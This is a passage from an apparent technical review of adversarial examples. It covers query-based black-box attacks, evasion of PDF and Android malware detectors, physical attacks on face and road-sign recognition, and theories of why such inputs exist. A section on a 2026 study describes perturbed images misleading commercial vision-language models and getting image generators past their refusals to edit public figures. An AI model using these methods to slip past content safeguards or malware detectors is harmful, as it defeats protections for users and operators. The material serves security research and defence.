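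The attack gets harder as the model returns less information. If the attacker sees only the top label and its probability, a small change to the original image reveals nothing about the desired class. The attack therefore starts with a picture of the desired class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the label. If the model returns only the label, the attacker can estimate how stable that label is by adding random noise many times and counting how often the label stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 per value and picked the desired classes at random.

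| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a median attack would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see full probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only labels, so hiding the scores makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

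In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) had already introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's labels and no gradients. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step, the algorithm tries a random sidestep that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the model still misclassifies the image, the algorithm tries a small step closer. It discards any move that makes the classification correct. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sidesteps should still be misclassified, so the algorithm shortens them when far fewer are.

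On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack found slightly smaller untargeted perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has full access to the model. However, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image on one of them, ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible perturbation can stop much sooner. After about 10,000 queries, one picture that had started as a Dalmatian looked to people like only a tiger cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models for recognizing brands and celebrities, although these were harder to attack and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

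The Boundary Attack wastes information, because it learns nothing from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put both outcomes to use. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Find a point very close to the decision boundary by binary search between the original image and a misclassified one.
2. Try many tiny random steps u from that point. Average the steps, counting each one as +u if the model is still wrong and −u if it is right. The average points away from the region of correct answers.
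3. Jump in that direction, halving the jump until it lands on an image that the model gets wrong.

Each answer in the second operation is a single bit, but averaging a few hundred of them gives a usable estimate of the gradient's direction. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The numbers below are the median L2 size of the perturbation after a given number of queries, so lower is better for the attacker.

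| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | Boundary Attack, chosen class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

In an image of that size, an L2 length of 9.75 corresponds to about 6 of the 255 brightness steps per value, and 0.84 to about half a step. HopSkipJump can therefore cause an error with a barely visible change using a thousand queries, and with 10,000 to 15,000 it roughly matches attacks that have full access to the model. Forcing a chosen class takes more queries, and the targeted version couldn't match full-access attacks on ImageNet within 25,000.

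Later work has further reduced the number of queries needed. *ADBA* (2024) drops the binary search when comparing two directions. It tries both at the same perturbation size, and if only one fools the model, the attacker keeps that one without having to locate the boundary exactly.

Query attacks give the defender more chance to notice than surrogate attacks do. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries took about 11 minutes and 1.2 million took about 11 hours. An operator could look for thousands of nearly identical images from one customer. An attacker with a surrogate sends all the queries in advance, using harmless-looking inputs, and can then attack any number of new images without trial and error on the target.

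### The PDF detector

In all of these attacks, the attacker can set each pixel freely. Someone who alters a malicious document has less freedom, because the document must still open and do its damage. Biggio, Corona and colleagues built this requirement into a gradient attack on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013).

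A PDF file consists of linked objects, such as pages and scripts, and keywords that state what each object is. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file and classified the list of counts. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document to the old one. The attacker can therefore raise the counts but never lower them. Biggio and colleagues expressed the problem as

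minimize g(x) − (λ/n)·Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

subject to x ≥ x⁰ and d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here x⁰ is the original list of counts and x is the altered one. The condition x ≥ x⁰ allows only insertions, and d_max is the number of keywords the attacker may add. The detector's score g is positive for malicious files and negative for benign ones, so the first term of the objective makes the file look less malicious.

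The sum pulls the file towards known benign files, x₁ to xₙ. The function k shrinks as the distance between the altered file and a benign one grows. With the settings in the experiments, a benign file that differs by 10 keywords contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one that differs by 50 contributes 0.007. The weight λ determines how much the sum matters compared with the score.

The attacker needs this second term because a detector's score is meaningful only near the data it was trained on, since training hardly constrains the score elsewhere. An attack that follows the score alone can move into a region with no real files and get stuck on a plateau where the score is still positive. If the attacker is using a surrogate, it may also disagree with the target there. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this by altering a handwritten 3 so that a classifier would read it as a 7. Without the second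 term, the altered digit fooled the classifier but hardly resembled a 7. With the term, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, half for training the detectors and half for testing them. Each detector was set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of benign files, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector almost always evaded a linear one by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword until its count reached the maximum of 100, then moved on to the next. A support vector machine with a curved decision boundary took more changes to evade.

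The neural networks at first seemed far more secure than either. But their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary, so an attack that followed only the score stopped after a few steps on most malicious files. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the attack towards benign files, it had a direction to follow again and evaded the networks much more often. The extra term made the attack on the linear detector slightly worse, since following the score alone already worked and moving towards benign files used up keywords.

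Biggio and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who trained a surrogate model on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth of the number used to train the target itself. Without the second term, evasion was only slightly less likely than with perfect knowledge. The test perhaps favoured the attacker, because the 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training files, and a real attacker would have to find similar ones.

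### From a list of features to a working program

Keyword counts are unusually easy to control in a file, since an attacker can raise the count for comments by inserting comments. Most features of software are harder to control. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function φ turns each object into its list. An attacker can compute the ideal list with a gradient, but then has to find a program that φ would turn into that list, and there may be several such programs or none.

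Changing the input to produce the desired features is easier with images, because backpropagation can trace a neural network's internal features back to the pixels. A tool that extracts features from a program usually has no gradient, so the attacker has to search through possible edits and check how each one changes the features. Edits also have side effects. Suppose adding a feature would lower an app's malware score by 2, but the only code that produces it also calls other functions, which raise the score by 0.5. The edit then lowers the score by only 1.5, which the classifier's gradient alone would not have shown.

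Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing such an attack has to specify:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker may be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do its job. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker relies on a set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look genuine to an analyst who examines it.
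- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive steps that involve no machine learning, such as removing code that never runs.

Earlier attacks on malware classifiers often failed at least one of these. For example, one well-known attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the permissions the app needs. The app still worked, but a simple check for permissions the code never used would have exposed the additions.

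Their own attack transplants working code from other Android apps into malware. They tested it using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, against a leading malware classifier called DREBIN and a version hardened against evasion. The attack evaded both classifiers and took a few minutes on average to produce each altered app, so they could generate thousands automatically. Research on images typically limits the size of the change in feature space, but they found that this limit is less relevant here because an attacker can transplant a large amount of code as long as the program works and looks normal. This kind of work was rare at the time. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years, only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those never produced a working program.

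### Objects in front of a camera

Attacks that use physical objects are similarly constrained. Someone who wants to fool a camera can alter a road sign or wear something unusual, but usually can't edit the image inside the system. The distance, angle and light change from one frame to the next, so a perturbation tuned to the exact pixels of one frame may fail on the next.

The usual solution is to optimize over many views at once:

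minimize the average over t of loss(t(x + δ), target class).

Each t is a way of seeing the object, such as from the left at dusk or from far away in sunlight. At every step, the attacker picks several views, computes the gradient of the loss for each and uses the average to update the pattern on the object. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points in each of ten views. One pattern lowers the lead by 10 in a single view and does nothing in the others, while another lowers it by 3 in every view. Attacking only a photograph of that single view would favour the first pattern, which works in one view out of ten, whereas averaging over the views favours the second, which works in all ten.

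Mahmood Sharif and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to fool face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They could change the colours of the frames by any amount but couldn't alter the face itself. They optimized the pattern over several photographs of the wearer so that it would still work if the wearer's pose changed slightly, and they penalized abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer can't reproduce. Pierazzi and colleagues classify this as a problem-space attack because the attacker has to make a wearable object that looks plausible to other people.

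Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did something similar with road signs. They optimized a perturbation over images of a stop sign from different distances and angles, so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. They restricted the perturbation to a few patches, which they printed as black and white stickers. The stickers were easy to see, but a driver would probably have taken them for vandalism. In the main experiments of both groups, the attacker had full access to the model. The results therefore show that a perturbation can still work after printing and from different viewpoints, but not how often it would transfer to an unknown model.

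### Current commercial models

Most of the transfer experiments above used small classifiers. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text, are far larger, and the leading companies keep the weights of their models secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich tested whether old transfer attacks still work on such models. They used public image encoders from the CLIP family, whose models convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to alter images, aiming to make each image's list resemble that of a different image or phrase. They showed the altered images to six production models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They chose PGD and a surrogate method from 2016 to find out how little skill an attacker needs.

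In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. In another test, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make each one resemble each of the other nine people. This test covered only the other four models because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people in images.

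| Model | Did not name the real person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

The gap between the columns is the usual one between untargeted and targeted attacks. This experiment is stronger evidence than the case studies because the researchers tested all 90 pairs of people instead of choosing images by hand. In further tests, image generators accepted most of the pictures they had refused to edit once those pictures were altered. One generator rejected every request to edit photographs of public figures but accepted 86% of the requests after the alteration.

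In most tests, the perturbations changed pixel values by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, but an attentive viewer could still notice faint features of the target on high-resolution images. Images with prominent text were much harder to attack, because the models could still read the words. To misrepresent a medicine box, the researchers had to allow changes of up to 32, and even then some answers mentioned the text on the original packaging. Long answers could also reveal the deception, for instance by naming a product that wasn't in the picture. Zhang and colleagues still consider their success rates a lower bound, because a determined attacker could try many variants in private and publish only one that works.

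How reliably a perturbation transfers depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Perturbations that make a model misrecognize an image have transferred consistently to commercial systems, in this work and in a 2025 study by Kai Hu and colleagues. Perturbations meant to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably. Zhang and colleagues think misrecognition attacks transfer because different models represent the basic content of images in similar ways.

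## Why are there such inputs close to almost every ordinary one?

Similar representations may explain why some perturbations transfer between models, but not why adversarial examples exist. A full explanation must explain why they lie so close to ordinary inputs, why models often misclassify them with high confidence, and why separately trained models often give the same wrong answer.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might resemble the rational numbers, which are extremely rare yet lie arbitrarily close to every point. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a rule that gives irrational numbers their true sign and rational numbers the opposite sign. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so the rule passes random tests, but every test number has misclassified neighbours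 arbitrarily close to it. The analogy accounts for this closeness, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule or why two networks would misclassify the same inputs.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, that small changes to many inputs add up, as they do in the gradient-sign attack on logistic regression. The shift in the score is ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so with enough inputs it can be large even when the weights are tiny. Suppose a linear model takes photographs with 270,000 values, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 0.007, the attacker can shift the score by about 19, enough to turn near certainty about one class into near certainty about another. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would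 typically move by about 0.04.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from mostly linear parts because those are easier to train. One common part is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are too linear to resist attacks that work on linear models.

Their theory also explains why models misclassify these inputs with high confidence. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the right direction, even far from any training example. When they fed 10,000 images of random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, it assigned a probability above one half to some digit for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, assigned no digit a probability above one half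 for any of the noise images. It still misclassified 55.4% of gradient-sign adversarial examples, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. When they tried to build deeper networks that behaved enough like this to resist attacks, the networks couldn't fit their training data.

To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. If so, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. They tested this by giving a linear model and an RBF network adversarial examples that a maxout network had misclassified. The linear model chose the maxout network's wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes overall. On the examples that each model got wrong, the linear model agreed with the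 maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Linear behaviour therefore seems to account for a good part of transfer, though they didn't claim that it accounts for all of it.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. If they did, averaging the predictions of several networks should remove them. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples made against it.

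### Is the problem really linearity?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the number of input values can't explain why these inputs are so close to ordinary ones, because the scores of ordinary images grow with it too. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 50 times as many pixels. A 99% error rate required a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels didn't help the attacker.

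They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right, so its score is about 0 for one class and 5,000 for the other, with the boundary at 2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.05 moves the score by 250, a tenth of what an attacker needs. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the right half grey, and people would also place that image halfway between the classes.

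The linear theory therefore also requires that the weights' contributions mostly cancel on ordinary inputs but all push the score in the same direction under attack. In the example with 270,000 values, this cancellation could keep the original score small enough for a shift of 19 to matter. Enlarging a digit doesn't create such cancellation, because it mostly copies information already there. The theory may still hold for photographs, where a network combines a huge number of weak clues, but the number of input values alone doesn't make a model vulnerable.

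A direct test of linearity gave evidence against the theory. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every region a straight line passes through, and applied it to lines from ordinary images to their gradient-sign adversarial versions. If a network were linear over that distance, the line would stay in one region, but it crossed many. It also tended to cross more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of tests on normally trained networks.

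Crossing many regions would matter little if the gradient stayed about the same, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%, and they concluded that the theory's basic assumption is false. Their result rules out treating these networks as nearly linear around an image, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that many small effects add up. A gradient-sign attack needs only a direction that raises the loss overall, and it had found one for each of these images.

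They also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". This is probably because slope matters more than linearity. In the formula, the shift depends on the size of the weights, and a function that is linear but nearly flat barely responds to a small perturbation. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, also found no simple relationship between linearity and robustness. They varied the curvature of each unit's nonlinear function in networks trained on adversarial examples. Robustness was highest at moderate curvature and fell when curvature was lower or higher, although they trained only one network per setting.

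### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own theory explains these inputs by where the decision boundary lies. Images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Training examples determine where the boundary passes between them, but they barely constrain its angle in directions where they hardly vary.

Suppose one class sits at the point (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), with the second coordinate almost exactly 0 in all the data. A vertical boundary through the origin is at a distance of 1 from both classes. If the boundary tilts by 84 degrees, it still separates them perfectly but passes within about 0.1 of each. The shortest path across it then runs almost entirely along the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the difference between the classes. In an image, a perturbation like this would look like noise. If the boundary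 is flat, moving an input twice the distance to it is enough to make the model as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one.

Tilting the boundary barely affects accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated that when the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the data.

They attributed the tilt to overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training examples. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s with seven different penalties on large weights, and measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the heaviest penalty and 83 degrees with the lightest. Under light penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the perturbations became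 small and noise-like, as in deep networks. A moderate penalty gave the lowest test error and avoided the worst adversarial examples.

This remedy depended on how the data were prepared. One standard preprocessing step rescales every direction to the same variance, including those in which the data hardly vary. After that step, the classifier had a test error of just 1.5%, but changing pixel values by around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter its answer.

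These experiments all used linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin only hypothesized that deep networks tilt in a similar way. Overfitting also doesn't explain well why perturbations made for one network fool another. Networks trained on different examples should overfit to different accidental patterns, yet Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations often transferred between networks trained on entirely separate images.

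### Changing a few values by a lot

An attacker can also change a few input values by large amounts. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) concluded in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that the attacker needs to change about m values when the network has m classes.

Such a network produces m scores. Within one linear region, each score is a linear function of the inputs. If the attacker freezes all but m inputs, reaching a chosen set of scores means solving m equations in m unknowns, which is nearly always possible. The solution may lie outside the region, where different equations apply, so the attacker proceeds in stages:

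1. Take any image y of the desired class, and trace the path that the scores follow as the original image x gradually turns into y.
2. Choose m + 1 inputs that may change, and return all the others to their values in x.
3. Solve the equations for the current region, and adjust the chosen inputs so that the scores follow the path until the edge of the region.
4. Repeat step 3 in the next region, until the scores equal those of y.

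The attacker changes one additional input because following the equations on the two sides of an edge can mean moving back and forth across it, and the extra degree of freedom offers a way past. The attack may take many stages, but it always changes the same m + 1 inputs, so its L0 size never exceeds m + 1.

An attacker also benefits from having many inputs to choose from, as Shamir and colleagues showed with a simpler problem. Twenty flat boundaries with random weights can divide a space into about a million cells, one for each combination of sides. A large change to one input pushes a point to a particular side of every boundary, so an attacker who could change only one input would need about a million to choose from to reach any cell. Changing two inputs in varying proportions reaches 40 cells, and 250 inputs form about 31,000 pairs, which gives 1.2 million cells in total, though many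 are repeats. In their experiments, 250 inputs covered about 35% of the cells, and the share rose quickly towards 100% as they added more inputs.

In tests on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy, the full method made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 of 784 pixels. Many individual runs failed, and none succeeded with 10 pixels. The network's confidence in the wrong digit is high because the method copies the scores of a real image.

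However, the method lets a pixel take any value, even darker than black or brighter than white, so the result may not be a valid image. The argument also doesn't work for L2 distance, because many small changes to the same pixels can add up to a large distance. It doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the equations depend on one network's weights. Shamir and colleagues did make a distinctive prediction, that adversarial examples with few changed values would still exist after adversarial training, because the training leaves a network piecewise linear with the same number of classes.

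### Patterns that are useful but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues located the cause in the data instead. They defined a feature as any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. A feature is robust if it still helps after an attacker has changed the input within the budget, and non-robust if it helps on ordinary inputs but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. Normal training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds.

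To show that non-robust features are really useful, they ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog. Do the same for the whole training set, with various classes.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
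5. Test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. In one version, each class always received the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then classify real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing. But the new networks classified ordinary test images correctly far more often than chance, although less often than networks trained on correct labels. They could have learned to recognize real cats only from the perturbations, so these must have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also contain.

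This explains why such inputs are so close to ordinary ones, because a small perturbation can by definition reverse a non-robust feature. It also helps explain the model's high confidence, since the model is responding to evidence that is reliable on ordinary images. If separate networks learn the same features from similar data, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by making adversarial examples for ResNet-50 and testing them on other architectures. The architectures that had learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool, though this is a correlation and something else could cause both. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, describes universal perturbations as further partial support. If one pattern pushes most images into the same few classes, the network probably uses it as a feature of those classes.

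Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved a mathematical version of this argument in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. For certain classification problems, any network of a fixed size that performs well must be unstable, in that arbitrarily small changes to at most two inputs make it fail on some of the data. A stable and accurate network exists for the same data, but its size has to depend on the data. In the proof, the accurate fixed-size networks fail because they pick up a feature that correlates well with the right answer but is unstable. More training data doesn't solve the problem. However, the theorem covers problems constructed for the purpose, and it guarantees the stable network's answers only within a radius that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. It shows that useful but fragile features can force a trade-off between accuracy and stability,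 but not that they do so in photographs.

More recent evidence comes from research on privacy. Attackers can sometimes use a face recognition model to reconstruct recognizable faces from its training set. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tried to prevent this by reversing adversarial training, so that the network relied on non-robust features. The share of reconstructions that a separate model matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5% on one large network. The networks became easier to fool, as the training was designed to make them. Their accuracy is more informative, because it remained higher than that of networks with competing privacy defences even though they relied less on anything a person could recognize.

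### Are some of them just bugs?

Preetum Nakkiran objected in a published 2019 reply, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", that showing some perturbations contain useful features doesn't show that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops the distinction between perturbations that use such features and those that don't. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any feature of the data. It also repeats the relabelling experiment and gets the same result, so the dispute is about how many adversarial examples the theory covers.

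Tanay and Griffin had already made a similar distinction between adversarial examples that come with a gain in accuracy, which correspond roughly to non-robust features, and those that come only from overfitting, which correspond roughly to bugs. Researchers can use the relabelling experiment to distinguish the two. If a perturbation exploits only an accident of one training run, a new network trained on relabelled images of that kind should learn nothing useful about ordinary ones. Such examples should also transfer poorly, because there is no reason to expect the same blind spot in another network. The original experiment succeeded, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation for standard attacks.

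Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the linear theory of Goodfellow and colleagues. A non-robust feature can be a sum of tiny correlations spread over thousands of pixels, and an attacker can reverse it by changing each pixel slightly. In that case, the linear theory describes how the perturbation works, and the non-robust feature explains why the network learned to respond to it.

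### Features packed into too little space

Another possible explanation comes from research into the inner workings of networks. This research treats a layer's internal state as a list of numbers, and each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent 100 features by letting their directions overlap, if few of the features occur together. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which activating one feature slightly activates others.

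Ordinary inputs contain few features at a time, so the interference between them is small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Raising each of those features by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the "cat" feature, without putting anything catlike in the image.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Networks pack features more densely when each one occurs rarely, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were. Denser packing generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training,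 in turn, reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only this second effect in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared versions trained against attacks of different strengths, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's state from a few features at a time. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. This measure is indirect, and anything else that simplified the internal state could also have improved the accuracy, although they couldn't think of a plausible alternative.

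*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the theory to transfer, where an input that fools one network also fools another. Correlations in the training data limit how a network can arrange its overlapping features, so networks trained on similar data should have similar weak points. Experiments on networks with artificially narrow layers supported this, and also indicated that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not required. That fits the older finding that logistic regression is easy to fool even though it has no hidden layer in which to pack features.

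Superposition and non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less need to pack them together. The features that networks dropped had interfered with others more, on average, than those they kept. But the proposal also weakens the ResNet-18 evidence. If a network becomes robust by losing non-robust features, superposition would decline as a side effect, whether or not it had contributed to the vulnerability.

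To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features in a real network without changing the features themselves. The network should then become much harder to fool if interference is the main cause, but stay about as vulnerable if the cause is the fragility of the features. So far, researchers have directly controlled superposition only in toy networks.

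## Why do such inputs not turn up in normal operation?

Cameras add noise to pictures and software compresses them, so a model in use constantly receives slightly altered inputs. These accidental changes rarely cause errors, even if almost every image has a misclassified neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie close to every number, and conjectured that the examples occupy "pockets" of such low probability that random sampling around an image almost never finds one.

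In their transfer experiments, crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made a small MNIST network misclassify every training digit, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the crafted changes, made it misclassify only 5% of the digits. These results slightly overstate the network's resistance to noise, because it had learned the training digits perfectly. But on new digits, noise of 0.1 raised a similar network's error rate only from 2% to 2.6%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

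### Random changes cancel out

The logistic regression example with 100 inputs shows why random changes so rarely have the effect of an attack. Each weight was 0.5 or −0.5, and the attacker lowered the score from 2 to −0.5 by moving every input by 0.05 in the direction that reduced it. If a coin toss decides the direction for each input instead, each move still changes the score by 0.025, but about half of the moves raise it. The score falls to zero only if the moves that lower it outnumber the others by at least 80, which requires at least 90 of the 100 to lower it.

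A random perturbation has about a 1.5 in 10¹⁷ chance of causing a misclassification. At a million tries a second, it would take about 2,000 years on average to find one that works. An attacker with access to the model can find one by computing a single gradient.

Such a large shift is rare because there are so many inputs. The coin tosses had to produce 80% of the worst-case shift, which was 2.5. With only ten inputs, nine harmful moves would be enough, and the tosses would produce at least that many about 1% of the time.

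Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random terms, gives a general bound. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of equal size, and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the chance of reaching at least a fraction t of the worst-case shift is at most

exp(−t²n/2).

For the example, with t = 0.8 and n = 100, the bound is about 1.3 in 10¹⁴, well above the exact figure. For a photograph with 270,000 values, the chance of reaching even a tenth of the worst-case shift is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸⁶. A typical random shift is only 1/√n of the worst case, which is a tenth in the example and about 1/520 for the photograph. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the model behaves as if it had fewer inputs, and random changes typically produce a larger fraction of the worst-case shift.

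### Close in distance, small in volume

Neural networks aren't linear, but similar reasoning applies to the space around an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) study the error set, meaning all the inputs that a model gets wrong. A test with random inputs estimates the probability of landing in this set, while an attacker cares about the distance to its nearest point. In two or three dimensions, a large region that comes close to a point usually fills a good share of the space around it, so the two measures roughly go together. In thousands of dimensions, such a region can come just as close while filling only a tiny share of that space.

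Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat, and that someone adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each value independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. So if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the distance d to the nearest error is

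d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the probability below it. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

Random noise is much longer overall than its component toward the boundary, because all n values in the input contribute to its length. That length is typically σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. Ford and colleagues take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of 0.17, which is close to that distance. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it has a length of 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. The model still classifies the noisy image correctly 99% of the time, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

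Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved a version of this for nonlinear classifiers. To change the classification of an input with n dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, a factor of about 400 for the ImageNet networks they tested. The proof assumes that the boundary between any two classes curves only slightly. They couldn't measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through image space. The boundary looked almost flat except at the corners where boundaries of different classes meet.

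Fawzi and colleagues also found that an attacker doesn't need one exact direction, because even a heavily restricted search does far better than chance. If the attacker may search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions, the factor shrinks from √n to √(n/m). A random 1% of the directions is therefore enough to find a perturbation only ten times as long as the smallest one, which may still be hard to see. On four networks, the average measured lengths were within 10% of this formula. In one demonstration, the perturbation could contain only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which left less than half a percent of the usual dimensions. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

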